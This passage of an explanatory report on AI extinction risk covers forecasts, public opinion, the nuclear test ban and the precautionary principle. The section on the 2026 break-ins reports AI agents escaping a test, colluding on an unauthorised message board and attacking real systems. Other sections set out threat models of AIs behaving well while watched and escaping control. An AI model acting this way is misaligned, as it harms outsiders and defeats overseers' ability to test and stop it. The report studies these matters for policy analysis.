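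That favours the experts on AI, but they did worse on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. They also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance quickly, and were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate short-range forecasters did not tend towards either high or low estimates of existential risk.

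Faster progress would call for a much higher estimate of the danger from somebody who mainly doubted that advanced AI was coming, but Alexander points out that most participants already expected it by 2100. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 0.225 per cent to only 1 per cent when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after such systems arrive, and progress such as a mathematics medal has little bearing on that.

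### AI researchers and Toby Ord

In 2024, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, published a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had written AI papers. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. So the fear extended beyond a few campaigners even before the AI agents of 2026. The figure is higher than the tournament's partly because "equally bad" outcomes include some in which people survive. Knowing how to build a model also gives researchers no special insight into how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

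The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates by cause in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, with most of the risk coming from AI, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, nuclear war at one in a thousand and natural pandemics at one in ten thousand, and judged the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. Ord counts permanent collapse as well as extinction, so his numbers ought to be higher than the tournament's, but this does not explain why he rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war when the superforecasters rated it five times as dangerous.

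Ord said his numbers were meant only to show the right order of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that they are still too high for engineered pandemics and climate change. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes produced a similar total, a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in this small field read each other's work.

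### The odds that company researchers gave in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work.

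This is far higher than the 1.1 per cent that the tournament's median AI expert gave for the whole period to 2050. TechSpot (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and is worried about superintelligence arising from systems that improve themselves. The day after his post, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, though people might survive such a loss.

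Sceptics suspect the motives behind such statements. In a broadcast on the public television station TPT, Amrith Ramkumar said that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, calls them regulatory capture, an attempt by companies to shape the rules for their own industry. That explanation fits a chief executive better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his job, or Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan. A better reason for caution is that people who already feared AI were more likely to go into alignment research, so the odds they give partly reflect who chose the work. They also see unreleased systems that outsiders do not, and nobody can tell from a single number how much prior fear and inside knowledge each contributed to it.

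### What the estimates rest on

Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural dangers is low. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used how long the human genus has lasted to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. This method doesn't work for dangers that people created in the last century, such as nuclear weapons, or are still developing, such as AI.

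Estimates of the extinction risk from nuclear war have several parts. Forecasters first estimate the chance of a war, using the two bombings in 1945 and the record of crises and near misses. Modellers then estimate how severe the nuclear winter would be and how many people would starve. Xia and colleagues calculated that even a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, whereas Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects. Forecasters rely mostly on judgement to estimate how likely billions of deaths would be to lead to extinction.

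Even forecasts of nuclear disaster, a danger eighty years old, vary a good deal. In a 2024 study that the Forecasting Research Institute announced on PR Newswire, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear disaster killing more than ten million people by 2045, and nuclear experts gave 5 per cent. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83 per cent chance of a nuclear disaster killing a tenth of humanity, over eighty times as many people, by 2050. The less deadly disaster should have been rated more likely, although different people made the two forecasts and the periods differ by a few years.

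Climate scientists have the firmest starting point, because they can test physical models against measured temperatures. Tournament participants of both kinds roughly agreed on how much the world would warm. The extreme cases are less settled. In one model cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, which adds 8°C of warming. The model's makers stress the uncertainty. Physical models also don't show how governments and farmers would respond to such warming.

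History is only a partial guide to the risk from pandemics. Records of natural diseases go back centuries and include the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population. There is no such record for engineered diseases, and specialists disagree about them about as widely as they do about AI. Ord puts the risk at one in thirty, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the likelihood of extinction extremely low.

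With AI, nearly everything depends on argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made his own argument easy to inspect by splitting it into steps and giving each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. Hadshar lists the first four, which run to 2070:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65 per cent);
- there are strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent);
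- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones that do (40 per cent);
- some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14 per cent. Carlsmith's figure for an outcome as bad as extinction was lower, about 5 per cent, because the damage might be less severe than that. The result is sensitive to small changes of opinion. Halving each of the four numbers gives less than 1 per cent, and setting each to 90 per cent gives 66 per cent.

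For AI, the first step looks more likely after progress that the tournament's forecasters failed to predict. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which AI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, is evidence that agents will sometimes get round the limits people set for them. It is poor evidence about whether a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it. There are data on the early steps for nuclear war and climate change, though not on the final one. For AI, data on even the early steps are only starting to appear.

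### Whether such estimates are worth anything

There is good support for the objection that estimates based on so little evidence are worthless. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed college graduates and found that their median estimate of extinction risk fell roughly a millionfold when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages and gave different examples. Specialists probably have steadier views, but nobody knows how much steadier. Published estimates for AI range from James Fodor's 0.0005 per cent to Ord's 10 per cent, a 20,000-fold difference.

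This is a strong reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but it does not justify replacing it with zero. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is also a judgement about something that has never happened. A critic who rejects all such judgements must reject the reassuring ones too, which leaves the likelihood of disaster unknown rather than low.

But ignorance about a danger does not make it large either. Before physicists switched on a powerful particle collider, some people worried that it might create a black hole or strange matter that would destroy the Earth. Nobody could rule this out from experience with the machine, and published estimates of the risk ranged from one in 50 million to one in 100,000. Physicists could instead point to cosmic rays, which constantly collide at much higher energies and have not destroyed the universe.

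Cosmic rays provided evidence that the collider was safe, but there is no similar natural evidence about machines cleverer than people. There are also reasons for concern about AI that did not apply to the collider: companies are trying to build the systems that people fear, agents have already broken out of their limits, and a head of alignment research says his company does not know how to make superintelligence safe. These reasons justify treating the risk as more than a logical possibility, but they do not establish whether it is closer to 0.4 per cent or 10 per cent.

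That may not matter for some decisions. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought it very unlikely to cause extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They seem to have thought that AI was more neglected in 2022, but that nuclear war deserved more money overall.

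### Why experts and the public reverse AI and climate change

On YouGov's lists of likely causes of extinction, about twice as many people chose climate change as chose AI. Ord and many others who study extinction put them the other way round. (The tournament had no extinction question about climate change, so it cannot settle the matter.)

The main reason is that extinction is much harder to cause than disaster. To end the species, something has to kill people in nearly every climate and country and leave any survivors unable to recover. Warming does its damage unevenly and over decades, so people can move, change crops and cut emissions as it gets worse. It could kill a great many people and still leave habitable land. The feared AI system, by contrast, could respond to what people did and block their attempts to recover. Someone may therefore think that climate change will certainly do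 more harm than AI this century, but that AI is more likely to cause extinction.

Members of the public who pick climate change from a list of dangers may not be separating how likely it is to do serious harm from whether it could cause extinction. They have seen fires and floods, and they know scientists agree that people are causing the warming and that it does serious harm. But few climate scientists predict extinction. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether there will be a catastrophe at all, but those who expect one often expect it to be total.

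The experts' ranking could still be wrong. If Kemp and colleagues are right about climate research, the risk from extreme warming may look small only because few people have studied it. A list of separate causes also leaves out how one danger can worsen another. Even if climate change never killed everyone directly, it could cause famines and conflicts that make nuclear war more likely or leave governments too weak to deal with a pandemic or a dangerous AI system.

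## How public worry forms and when it changes policy

People judge a danger by more than the number of people it is likely to kill. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people about thirty activities and technologies, including nuclear power, and looked for what the frightening ones had in common. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* explains the method. Respondents scored each danger on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it by choice, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The researchers then looked for scores that rose and fell together.

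### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic found that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the pattern. Dread is high when a danger seems deadly and uncontrollable, when people face it without choosing to, and when it could cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. Unfamiliarity is high when the danger is invisible, little is known about it, and its effects are delayed. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* adds a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

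Nuclear power came near the top on both of Slovic's dimensions. Radiation is invisible and can cause cancer decades later, and a reactor accident could affect a whole region. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an attempt to measure how much dread reduces support for nuclear power. Researchers gave people information about the emissions and health risks of different technologies and asked them to design an electricity supply that would halve emissions by 2050. They concluded that people would choose a lot more nuclear power if they did not dread it. Nuclear war is different because people dread it but think it fairly unlikely.

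Climate change seems worse because people cannot control it, according to Hot or Cool, a sustainability institute. But the institute also lists delayed harm as something that makes a danger seem smaller, and much of the harm from warming is delayed. After decades of news coverage, most people are familiar with the subject.

AI is harder to place, because the word covers both a chatbot that people choose to use and a future system that nobody could switch off. Chatbots are familiar, and in August 2025, 62 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they understood what AI was at least fairly well. Nobody has seen the future system, which would have nearly every feature that raises dread. Two people who agree about both can therefore give very different answers about "AI" if they have different systems in mind.

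Research on how people perceive the risks of AI has so far concentrated on systems built for particular tasks. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers studies of such systems, mostly in health, finance and consumer behaviour. Familiarity, trust and privacy all influenced how risky people thought the systems were, but few researchers had studied how these opinions form.

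People also tend to think that useful technologies are safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that researchers have found this pattern for technologies from gene technology to nuclear energy. If it held for extinction risk, people should worry less as AI becomes more useful. But in the one comparison in the polls, Americans who often used AI tools in 2023 were much more worried about extinction than those who never used them. This is only weak evidence against the pattern, because early users were probably unusual in other ways.

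Psychologists disagree about how much of the variation in perceived risk the two dimensions explain. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that they leave most of it unexplained. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 dangers, including AI and nuclear energy, and found that the nine characteristics explained about 82 per cent of the variation. Both could be right, because Hussain and his colleagues were predicting the average rating of each danger, and averaging removes the differences between people.

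They also found that dread and unfamiliarity were less distinct than Slovic had thought. One dimension, mostly dread but overlapping with unfamiliarity, mattered far more than any other, though several weaker ones were also linked to how risky people thought a danger was. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which covers COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, the nine measures did not always form the usual two groups. The theory is useful for explaining why some dangers frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest, but less useful for predicting what a particular voter thinks about AI.

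### How bad people think extinction would be

Slovic's method was not designed for a danger that would kill everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had proposed a way to find out whether people see extinction as different in kind from other disasters, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) turned it into an experiment. The researchers described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or between 80 and 100 per cent dead.

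The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who counts deaths will choose it. Someone who thinks mainly of humanity's future will choose the second, because survivors could rebuild after anything short of extinction. Parfit chose the second, but only 23 per cent of the Britons and 19 per cent of the Americans did.

Other participants answered altered versions of the question:

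| Version | Britain: last 20% the greater loss (%) | United States: last 20% the greater loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 |
| Catastrophe leaves people infertile instead of killing them | 47 | 29 |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50 | 39 |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77 | 67 |

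More people thought extinction was uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, probably because the deaths themselves upset people less. Reminding participants about the future also had a large effect, which suggests many had not been thinking about it. The infertility result is weaker because the increase among Americans could have been due to chance.

The majority may not have been mistaken, because Parfit's answer depends on how much weight people give to lives that have not begun, and philosophers disagree about that. The utopia version also assumed a future without war, crime or sadness, which nobody can guarantee. But the experiment helps explain why the public and specialists in extinction risk rank dangers differently. Someone who sees little difference between losing most of humanity and losing all of it has only a weak reason to rank AI above nuclear war or climate change on the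 grounds that an AI disaster might leave no survivors.

### The probability that would make extinction the top priority

Low estimates of the risk of extinction do not seem to explain why people give it a low priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested this explanation in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent. The American figure is close to the 6 per cent that the experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the Chinese figure is well above it.

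Respondents were then asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. About seven in ten Americans gave a figure higher than their own estimate of the likelihood of extinction.

The answers depended heavily on whether people had to choose between priorities. When asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of it should be the very highest priority. When Americans in a separate study ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only better transport and fewer car crashes. Polls on AI show the same gap between how much people worry about a risk and how much priority they give it, so the gap is probably not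 peculiar to AI.

In one of two attempts to change people's priorities, the researchers first asked participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made extinction look worse by comparison, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But when the same participants divided resources between extinction and other issues, they gave extinction hardly any more weight than the control group did.

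The other attempt was a ten- to fifteen-minute lesson in expected value, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Most participants learned to do the calculation, but their priorities did not change. The lesson even lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed and that estimates of extinction risk do little to shape them. The results fit that view, although one short lesson is a weak test. The estimates are also unreliable. Rethink Priorities' median of about 15 per cent for extinction from AI alone was three times the figure Coleman's American participants gave for all causes combined. Campaigners who publicise higher probabilities will probably not change public priorities much.

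Beliefs about who controls the outcome may matter more. The social psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues found that about a third of Americans think of the end of the world as personal and imminent. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that people who expect the end in their lifetime fear dangers such as AI and climate change more, and want costly action to stop them. But people who believe the end is in God's hands are less willing to bear such costs. (Many of Billet's participants had in mind the collapse or transformation of civilisation, which is one reason his share is so much higher than the polls on extinction would suggest.)

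### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics assume that people can worry about only so much, so that a new fear replaces an old one.

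Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI's existential risk distract people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities in the first experiment, the likelihood and impact of various outcomes in the second, and all of these in the third.

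The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people's ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample and found no such drop. People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

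The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one fear pushes out another in readers' minds, at least right after they have read a few headlines. Critics can still argue that one concern displaces another in institutions, because a parliament has limited time for AI bills and a foundation has limited money. The experiments did not test how institutions use that time or money.

### Party and ideology

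It is hard to keep legislating on a danger that only one party takes seriously. Americans are far more divided by party over climate change than over AI. When YouGov asked them in August 2025 to choose the most likely causes of extinction, 56 per cent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. AI was chosen by 12 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans.

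That six-point gap on AI means little. The sample included only 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, so the gap could be due to chance. Respondents could also choose no more than three dangers, and most Democrats used one of their choices on climate change. Two months later, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and still concluded that AI was not a polarised issue.

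By September 2026 the situation had changed. Some of the surveys compare parties and others compare ideologies. These are not interchangeable, because many Democrats do not call themselves liberal.

| Date | Question | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Liberals (%) | Conservatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | – | – | 42 | 45 |
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75 | 78 | – | – |
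| August 2025 | AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | 12 | 18 | – | – |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end humanity | 46 | 37 | – | – |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | – | – | 61 | 44 |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53 | 29 | – | – |

The evidence for the ideological trend is stronger than for the party trend, because YouGov measured the same concern at both dates. The gap between liberals and conservatives grew from three points in 2023 to seventeen in 2026. The party figures come from four different questions, so they cannot be used to measure how far opinion moved. But Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats in the August 2023 poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023) and on the 2025 list, and less worried in both 2026 surveys. The widest party gap is in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits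 from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where independents, at 45 per cent, were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

Worry about AI may be turning partisan, as worry about climate change did. The seventeen-point gap between liberals and conservatives is well under half the party gap on climate change. So far, it has come from liberals becoming more worried, while conservatives' level of worry has not changed.

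Current politics seems a more likely cause of the split than a deep difference in temperament. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) linked conservatism to greater dislike of AI in tasks with serious consequences, and traced the link to dread. On that basis, conservatives should have reacted more strongly to the news of 2026. But President Trump's administration has promoted rapid AI development, and voters often adopt the views of leaders they trust on unfamiliar subjects. If that explains the split, it could shrink or reverse when the leaders change.

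Americans are divided over the danger of AI, but most still agree on at least one remedy. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Republicans make up about a third of the adult population, so even if the other 14 per cent were all Republicans, most Republicans must have agreed.

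### Castle Bravo and the 1963 test ban

Support on that scale does not produce a law by itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, politicians, officials and lobbyists mostly decide what happens. Events can change this by making the public care more about the issue and by frightening leaders. The history of nuclear testing shows both effects and how long they can take.

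On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but it was fifteen, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert also fuelled the reaction. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands, and the Americans took two to three days to evacuate them. Dust also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The men came home with radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

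In Japan, a petition against hydrogen bombs gathered more than 30 million signatures. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks of the explosion. Because fallout reached countries far from the Pacific, the campaign spread to them too. Strontium-90 in the fallout behaves like calcium in the body, so it passed from grass into milk and then into children's bones. In the late 1950s, researchers in St Louis began collecting milk teeth and found that their strontium levels were rising, a measurement parents could understand even if they could do nothing about the chance of nuclear war.

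Protest helped bring about an agreed moratorium on nuclear testing, but no treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the following month it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States also resumed testing, and there were more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year.

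In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments were close to war. On the day they settled the crisis, President Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and listed a test ban among the matters to take up next. Their negotiators still could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so in July 1963 they left underground tests out and finished the text in under two weeks. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force in October 1963, more than nine years after the Castle Bravo test.

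Probably neither the protests nor the crisis would have been enough alone. Eight years of worry about fallout had produced only a moratorium that collapsed. The crisis made both leaders want an agreement, and the campaigners had already proposed one. An agreement was also easier to reach because only three countries had to accept it at first, each could detect the others' atmospheric tests from a distance, and all could keep developing weapons by testing underground.

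Public fear of fallout had led to a treaty that mostly dealt with fallout, the harm people could see. Fallout declined, although France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere for years. The superpowers kept building warheads, and much of the protest movement faded. The danger of nuclear war, which had frightened Russell and Einstein more than fallout, remained.

### The AI break-ins of 2026

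AI's closest equivalent to Castle Bravo came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

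Other companies reported similar incidents. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

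As with Castle Bravo, experts ran a test, misjudged what would happen, and harmed outsiders. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". But nobody died, and many people would not have recognised the names of the companies attacked. A computer intrusion also causes no harm like strontium in teeth, which families can picture and laboratories can measure year after year.

The polls that followed showed strong support for action. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It is hard to say how much of this came from the break-ins, because a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic also drew enormous attention that month.

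Lawyers and legislators reacted faster than they had in the 1950s. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

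Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, there was a lawsuit, a bill and a plan to investigate, but no new American law against what had frightened people. That is not slow compared with the nuclear test ban, which took from 1954 to 1963. But at that pace, a treaty on AI would arrive around the end of 2035, and some of the most worried researchers expect the greatest danger before then.

The response may also be as narrow as the test ban, which moved nuclear tests underground without settling whether anyone should have hydrogen bombs. The lawsuit and the Commission's inquiries concern how companies contain and test their models. Better containment would prevent a repeat of July 2026, but it would not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.

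Public attention may not last long enough for anything broader. *Apocalypse now or later* (2024), a study of Italians' fear of nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine, describes public interest in the subject as fading within months. Fallout stayed in the news for years because each new nuclear test added more. A series of AI incidents could also keep AI risk in the news, but people might get used to them, especially if each one ends without serious injury.

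More seriously, a warning event may not come before irreversible damage. The test ban depended on a warning that people survived, the Castle Bravo test, which hurt hundreds of people but left the rest of the world time to react. The Cuban missile crisis, which persuaded the two leaders, was a much more dangerous warning because it could easily have become the war they feared. Chernobyl and the discovery of the ozone hole also alarmed governments while they could still respond.

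There is some reason to expect such warnings from AI. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so at least some current agents misbehave in ways that investigators can reconstruct. Weaker systems may cause visible trouble for years before anyone builds one that people could not stop. But a system that could plan against its overseers would have good reason to behave well until they could no longer switch it off. If developers correct every fault they notice, the faults that remain might also be ones nobody can see. Governments that wait for an AI disaster as persuasive as the Cuban missile crisis are therefore assuming that it will happen before anyone builds an unstoppable system, and that people will survive it.

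## The case for acting before damage is irreversible

People who want governments to act on AI before a disaster are borrowing an argument from environmental policy. It starts with harm that accumulates. Much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to the last, and stopping them does not bring back the old climate. Other harm arrives at a threshold. Fertiliser can wash into a shallow lake for years with little visible effect, until algae take over and the water turns green. The lake may then stay green even if farmers cut the fertiliser back to a level that once left it clear.

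When damage could be irreversible, proof tends to come late, because effects lag behind their causes and sometimes the only way to confirm a threshold is to cross it. By then repair may be impossible, as it is when a species dies out. A government that waits for proof will therefore get it too late to use it, so governments have to act on incomplete evidence.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails. Factory smoke clears soon after the factory shuts, so a government that waits for better evidence about smoke can still correct its mistake, although some people will have suffered while it waited.

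Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted in 1992, governments should not delay cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment merely because they lack "full scientific certainty". According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, this was the first worldwide statement of the approach, usually known as the precautionary principle.

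The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle is mild. It bans nothing and says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Campaigners and scientists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and said that whoever wants to carry out an activity should bear the burden of proof. Much of the disagreement about precaution arises because critics attack the Wingspread version while supporters defend the Rio one.

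### From pollution to AI

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The 25 co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

One proposed route to disaster is gradual, like a build-up of pollution. As AI systems become cheaper and faster than people, a company or army that still pays staff to check the machines' decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't. Control then passes to machines a little at a time, even though no machine planned to take it. In another proposed route, an autonomous system with goals nobody intended becomes good enough at hacking and persuasion to gain money and allies and copy itself across the world's servers. Once it crosses that threshold, people can no longer stop it.

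Proof of danger would come late with AI too. Bengio and his colleagues note that current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, since a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting. A more advanced system might also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem environmental scientists don't have when they sample a lake.

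The co-authors mostly want preparation. They estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and they call on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want strict rules that take effect automatically when models reach set levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Developers of the most powerful models would have to make a safety case, as aircraft makers already do. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays within limits set by government. Governments would also need the power to license such systems and halt their development.

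One argument for acting early is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. This is easier to accept for funding research and training inspectors than for halting AI development. If the danger proves imaginary, research and training will have wasted some money and some careers, while a halt would also have given up whatever good the technology might have done.

The evidence is also weaker than it was for the environmental cases. Scientists knew how carbon dioxide traps heat long before they could say how much the world would warm, whereas researchers still dispute whether the feared mechanism would operate in AI at all. Principle 15 allows action without full certainty but doesn't specify how little evidence is enough.

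### What waiting is worth

Economists have a way of calculating whether to delay an irreversible decision, such as building on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by the French economist Claude Henry the same year showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now known as quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

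Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company deploy a powerful AI system. Deploying it now brings an immediate benefit of 10. After that, there is a 90 per cent chance that the system is safe and brings another 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it causes a permanent loss of 1,000. If the government waits, it forgoes the 10 and decides later.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = 0 |
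| Wait, and find out meanwhile whether the system is safe | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| Wait, and find out nothing | 0 |

If the government learns during the wait whether the system is safe, it deploys the system only if it is safe and so avoids the loss. If it doesn't learn this, it faces the same gamble without the initial 10. That gamble is worth −10, so the government does better never to deploy, which is worth 0. Waiting therefore gains nothing when people can learn whether the system is safe only by deploying it.

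*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines the quantity as how much more waiting is worth to someone who will use the new information than to someone who ignores the prospect of getting any. Here that is 90 minus 0, or 90. The same reasoning can favour waiting even when a project looks good. If the chance of disaster were 5 per cent, deploying at once would be worth 10 + 95 − 50, or 55, and many officials would approve it. But waiting for the answer would be worth 95.

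Irreversibility alone does not justify waiting, as Arrow and Fisher made clear. If the immediate benefit in the original example were 150 instead of 10, deploying now would be worth 140 and waiting only 90. A government that expected the system to end a deadly pandemic might reasonably deploy it immediately.

What the government learns by waiting may also be unreliable. Suppose a test always passes safe systems but catches only half the dangerous ones. The government would then deploy some systems that cause the loss of 1,000, and waiting would be worth 40 instead of 90. If the test caught only one dangerous system in ten, waiting would be worth nothing. Even a long delay achieves very little if the tests are poor, which is why it matters so much whether an AI system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

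Whether people can learn without deploying depends on what they want to know. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a company that has to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were more like the forest example. AI involves both kinds of question, because researchers can examine a model's inner workings in a laboratory but would struggle to predict how hundreds of millions of people will use it.

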